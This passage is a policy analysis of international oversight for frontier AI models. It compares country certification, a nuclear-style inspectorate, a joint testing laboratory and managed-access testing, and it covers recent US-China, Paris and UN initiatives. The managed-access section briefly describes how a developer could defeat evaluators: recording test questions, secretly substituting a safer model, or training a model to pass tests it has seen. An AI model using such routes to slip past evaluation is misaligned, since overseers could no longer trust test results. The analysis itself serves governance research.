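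The threat's effectiveness depends on which countries belong. Suppose Country A's companies earn $60 billion a year from foreign sales, and licensing the unsafe model brings in another $5 billion. If member countries account for 80% of the foreign sales, losing the certificate costs $48 billion a year. If the large economies stay out and members account for only 5%, it costs $3 billion, and Country A gains by breaking the rules. Country A breaks even when members make up about 8% of its foreign market.

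But exclusion would hurt the importers too. If hospitals and banks in Country B already depended on Country A's models, Country B's government would have a reason to oppose withdrawing the certificate. Punishing a large exporter would also harm other countries more than punishing a small one.

The scheme also depends on a prediction that has not come true. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would regulate developers themselves, and thought licensing or something close to it was likely within a few years. In late 2026, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had no federal licensing of AI models. An IAIO that applied its standards would have had to refuse the United States a certificate, and member states would have had to give up American AI or ignore their own rules.

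The researchers wanted governments to agree on milestones at a summit and then settle the organisation's structure within six months. Governments did not do this at any of the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi. The researchers also suggested that a smaller group could start first and admit others later, which looks more realistic now. A small group would have less market power, but an IAIO of large importers could still matter to an exporter.

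### What aviation does

The scheme borrows most from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines and airports. It does not license pilots or approve aircraft, and it can't ground them. Countries enforce its standards on one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet them and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's.

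Trager and colleagues find similar arrangements in shipping and finance. Ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect the International Maritime Organization's standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. It assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and it would be good for an AI certifier to do the same.

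The Boeing 737 MAX shows the strength and the weakness of this system. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, followed by the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Other countries could protect their passengers without waiting for the United States, which had approved the design. But American aviation regulators had an excellent reputation at the time, and a general audit of their competence would probably not have revealed the flaw in one piece of Boeing's software. A certificate for a country shows that its regulator usually does good work. If a single mistaken licence could lead to a catastrophe, other governments might reasonably also want to know about the particular model being licensed.

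Software is also harder to turn away than an aircraft. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, as did one covering Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A country trying to keep out AI from an uncertified neighbour would have a similar problem, because it would have to work out which AI each foreign website and product used. If a model's weights were free to download, an import ban would do little except stop law-abiding businesses from using it.

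As evidence for enforcement through trade, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. However, the treaties that did well in that study were themselves about trade and finance. A safety treaty enforced by trade bans might do as well, but the study supports that only indirectly.

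### Inspectors on the nuclear pattern

Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed a stronger body in May 2023. They thought the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposed body would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models.

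The IAEA's inspectors compare the nuclear material they find with what a country has declared. This works because the material is physical and the dangerous quantity is roughly known. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure for a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, since inspectors can count chips. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of specialised AI chips, each with its own identification number. But computing power measures the size of a training run rather than how dangerous the resulting model is.

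Each outgoing IAEA board reserves ten seats on the next board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If a country breaks the rules, the board can refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto action. If an AI inspectorate used the same procedure, the Chinese or US government could protect its own developers.

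A country can refuse inspection even without a veto. North Korea turned down a special IAEA inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors made its refusal visible, which gave other governments years of warning. A warning about an AI model might be much less useful, because a developer can copy and deploy a finished model within hours.

The nuclear bargain is also a poor fit for AI because an AI version would exempt the countries with the most dangerous models from mandatory inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, and the five countries it recognises as having them accept inspections voluntarily.

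### A laboratory that governments share

Governments could instead set up a joint laboratory to test the models. The member governments would agree on the tests and thresholds, the laboratory's own staff would examine each frontier model before release, and the members would vote on the result.

A shared testing team would save scarce experts a lot of work. If ten national institutes each assigned five people for 20 working days to every one of 12 new models a year, they would use 12,000 working days in total. One shared team could do each test once and use 1,200. Countries with no institute could use the results too. Trager and colleagues see a similar benefit in their scheme, under which the IAIO could monitor companies directly for countries that asked it to.

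The hard part of certification by a multinational body is choosing the voting rule. Suppose five governments judge each model, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Under majority voting, they would clear a dangerous model less than 1% of the time. If all five had to agree to block a model, they would clear a dangerous one 41% of the time, because a single mistaken vote would prevent the block. Requiring all five to agree before release would almost never let a dangerous model through, but it would hold back 41% of safe ones.

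These figures make any voting rule look more reliable than it would be, since all five governments would rely on the same tests and might be misled together. Governments also vote according to their interests. If a developer's home government always voted for release, a body that needed a unanimous vote to block a model could never block that developer's models.

The table below shows how the three designs divide the work. The last row describes one possible version of a joint laboratory, because governments have not agreed on its terms.

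| Design | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who votes | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The IAIO, with national regulators | National regulators | A board with seats for countries with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society; voting rule undecided | A company that refuses the terms gets no licence; a country that refuses them loses access to members' markets |
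| Nuclear-style inspectorate | Member countries, by treaty | International inspectors | A board of countries, with seats reserved for the most advanced | The board refers the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action |
| Joint laboratory | Member governments | The laboratory's staff | Member governments | Members ban the model, if their own laws allow it |

### Testing a model without taking it away

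A developer won't willingly hand its weights to a body that employs officials from a rival country. Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies to the home regulator, partly because some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

The testers have secrets too, since a developer that saw their questions could train its model to pass.

Managed access, a practice from arms control, is a partial answer to this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one country can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some rooms they pick at random, but it has to make every reasonable effort to address their suspicions in some other way.

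The inspectors could test an AI model at the developer's premises, on the developer's computers and with no outside connection, so that the weights stayed there. Limiting the number of questions they could ask the model would make it harder to train a copy on its answers. The inspectors would take away only an agreed result, such as whether the model was above or below the threshold. The developer could also give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight is altered, so that they could later check whether the company had released the same model.

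METR's arrangement with Anthropic is some evidence that this can work, but METR is an American non-profit that Anthropic chose. It would take far more trust for Anthropic to let in Chinese officials, or for a Chinese company to let in American ones.

There are also several technical problems. The developer owns the computers, so it could record the test questions or secretly substitute a safer model. Some chips can process data while hiding it from the machine's owner, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken such protections, and a developer or government would always have that access. The fingerprint covers only the weights, although a model's safety also depends on filters and monitoring that the company can change quickly. The most thorough tests require deep access, such as permission to retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests, and a nervous developer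 would most want to forbid this kind of access.

The chemical weapons treaty is also a weak precedent in practice, because no country requested one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years. For now, the case for managed access is strongest between allies. Two governments that already share intelligence could try it on one model and publish the problems they found.

### Who would control the judge

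A treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify, while companies often revise their frameworks within months. In aviation, countries avoid this problem by keeping the technical rules out of the treaty. Two-thirds of ICAO's governing council can adopt a new standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member countries object. Any country that can't comply must notify the others. An AI treaty could likewise set only the purposes and voting rules and leave the tests to a technical committee.

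That would make the committee powerful, and most people qualified to sit on it work in a few countries, often for the developers. If an American industry body writes its tests first, a multinational body may simply adopt them.

The leading countries would also want more than an equal vote. Trager and colleagues think it can be necessary to give them more, because otherwise they might not join. The options they describe are votes weighted by something like the size of a country's economy, permanent seats on the board, and decisions by consensus, which in practice favours powerful countries. If votes were weighted by economic output, the United States and China would together have somewhat over 40% of the votes, enough to block anything that needed a two-thirds majority.

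An AI body could also be organised like the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. The council's members sit in three chambers with equal voting power, representing environmental, social and economic interests. An AI body could give one chamber to countries with frontier developers, one to all other countries, and one to independent experts and civil society. If decisions needed a majority in every chamber, the leading countries could still block a rule but couldn't impose one. This would partly answer the objection that countries without frontier developers bear the industry's risks but have no say, though it would also make decisions slower.

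A certifier would not cover most frontier models unless the United States and China joined. If both did, each would have to accept judgements about its own companies from a body in which its main rival had a vote. Chip exports make agreement harder. Trager and colleagues propose offering access to chips as a reward for good regulation, but the US government restricts China's access to stay ahead. China would have little reason to seek a certificate if it expected Washington to withhold the chips anyway.

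### Washington and Beijing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators and for global cooperation on the pace of AI development. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed the idea of slowing down but did not help work out the details.

Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to continue talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

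Even a warning channel needs a threshold for which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests including break-ins by AI agents to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on incidents should be easier to agree on than a limit on what models can do, because both sides can see that a hospital has lost its computers, but the warning would come after the damage had begun.

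The dialogue might move closer to model testing. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries could exchange methods without showing each other their models. This could help because countries that test for different things can't agree on a limit.

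Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The two leaders' clearest agreement concerned military AI, where Trager and colleagues had expected slower progress than in civilian regulation. It may have been easier because neither country had to let anyone check its compliance.

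Trump also said after the trip that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the American lead was the best defence against them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, and little about the Shenzhen meeting suggests he was wrong.

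### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety, whose text appears as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories state that no single country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models.

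Developers promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. They also agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and to build in ways of shutting the models down. Governments agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. If companies don't classify their worst results as sensitive, a shared repository would improve on the Seoul commitments, under which each company reports in its own way.

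Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first countries to sign the Paris Call, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Britain, Japan and the United States, represented by Bessent, took part but were not among the first signatories. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

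In a later video message to a United Nations summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Macron said that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Trager and colleagues also want to make market access conditional, but their certificate would require a regulator that enforces the rules, while Macron's proposal would require only a signature. A company could sign the principles and still keep its own thresholds and judge its own models.

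The United Nations has the widest membership of any body that could host a certifier. In 2024, all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to more cooperation on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither has a mandate to test or approve models.

At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A testing regime could grow into a joint laboratory or a body that certifies countries, but Guterres was asking governments only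 to begin discussions. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Guterres, who was near the end of his term, said he would urge his successor to make the framework a priority.
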